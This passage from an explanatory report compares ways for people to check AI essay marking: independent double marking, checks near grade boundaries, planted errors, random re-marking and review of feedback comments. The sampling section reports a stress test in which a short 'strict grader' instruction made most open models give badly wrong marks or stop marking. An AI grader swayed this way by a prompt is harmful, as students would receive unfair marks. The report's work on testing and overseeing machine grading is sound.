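Separate human and machine marks avoid anchoring, provided the person who settles a disagreement reads the essay before seeing either mark. *Assessing instructor-AI cooperation for grading essay-type questions in an introductory sociology course* (2025) recommends comparing marks in this way to find inconsistent marking by instructors, so the second marker shouldn't assume that the machine is at fault. Williamson adds that boards would have to monitor whether disagreements affected some groups of students more than others.

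The extra work depends on how often the machine and the human marker disagree. If a second marker read every essay that the machine put in a different degree band from the first marker, the error rates in the OpRaise study imply rereading 74 to 130 of the 200 essays, which would take roughly 18 to 33 extra hours. With a machine that inaccurate, the comparison would mostly turn up the machine's errors.

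#### Checking near the boundaries

*Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) reports that Claude Code's total marks on handwritten university exams had a correlation of 0.97 with human marks but were 0.68 marks higher on average. A difference that small matters mainly to students close to a grade boundary.

Boundary checks suit New Zealand's pass-or-fail test better than a British degree, which has a boundary every ten marks from 40 to 70. In the middle of that range, six out of every ten possible marks are within three of a boundary (57 to 62, for example). A university that checked them all would read most of the essays, and three marks would still be too narrow a margin for models whose average error is five to eight. Williamson also questions the fairness of these checks, because students whose essays go to a person are in practice assessed on slightly different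 criteria from the rest.

#### Planting known errors

Planting errors tests the human checker rather than the machine, which the first three designs test. Exam boards already do something similar with seed scripts. Suppose organisers plant 20 wrong marks and the markers correct 16 of them, or 80 per cent. If the markers also correct 24 of the machine's real errors, the machine probably made about 24 / 0.8 = 30, and about 6 remain. The estimate works only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. The organisers must remove every planted mark before results go out.

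#### Sampling

Re-marking a small random sample of scripts is enough to expose a failure that affects scripts generally. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, Habibullah, Alshoibi and Alshiekh (2026) had language models mark a computer vision exam out of 35. The best set-up had an average error of 1.64 marks, while two human markers differed by 2.61. But when the researchers added a short instruction to be a strict grader, 14 of 17 openly available models had average errors of at least 8 marks or stopped marking properly. A person re-marking a handful of scripts would notice errors of that size.

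Checking a sample of 20 essays could easily miss rarer errors, though, and corrects only the essays checked. Williamson also asks whether a board that found a bad mark it could not explain would have to re-mark everything.

### What carries over to feedback

An essay can get the right mark and a misleading comment. Suppose an economics student defines elasticity correctly but gets a machine-generated comment that the definition is wrong. The mark may still be fair, so comparing marks would not reveal the error, and the student would have no reason to appeal. But the student may then use a wrong definition in the exam. Lu and colleagues cite research in which errors in AI feedback harmed students' learning.

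Boundary checks don't work for feedback comments, because comments don have boundaries. Comparing separately written comments is also difficult, since two good markers can write completely different things about the same essay. The other three designs can be used for comments. Markers can make notes before they see the draft, as in Jisc's dual marking, organisers can plant false comments, and a second marker can check a random sample of feedback against the essays.

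The finding about harsh marks may not apply to comments. FeedbackWriter's assistants said that the system usually erred by being too strict, and that they preferred this. They could check the essay for anything it had wrongly marked as missing, but if it wrongly approved something, one of them said, "I might skip over something." This evidence comes from interviews, not measurements, but it fits one part of the Greek results, in which the lenient mark left the larger gap under both labels.

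A missing comment is probably the hardest error for a marker to catch. Universities could test for this too, by deleting an important comment from some of the machine's draft feedback and counting how often the marker restores it.
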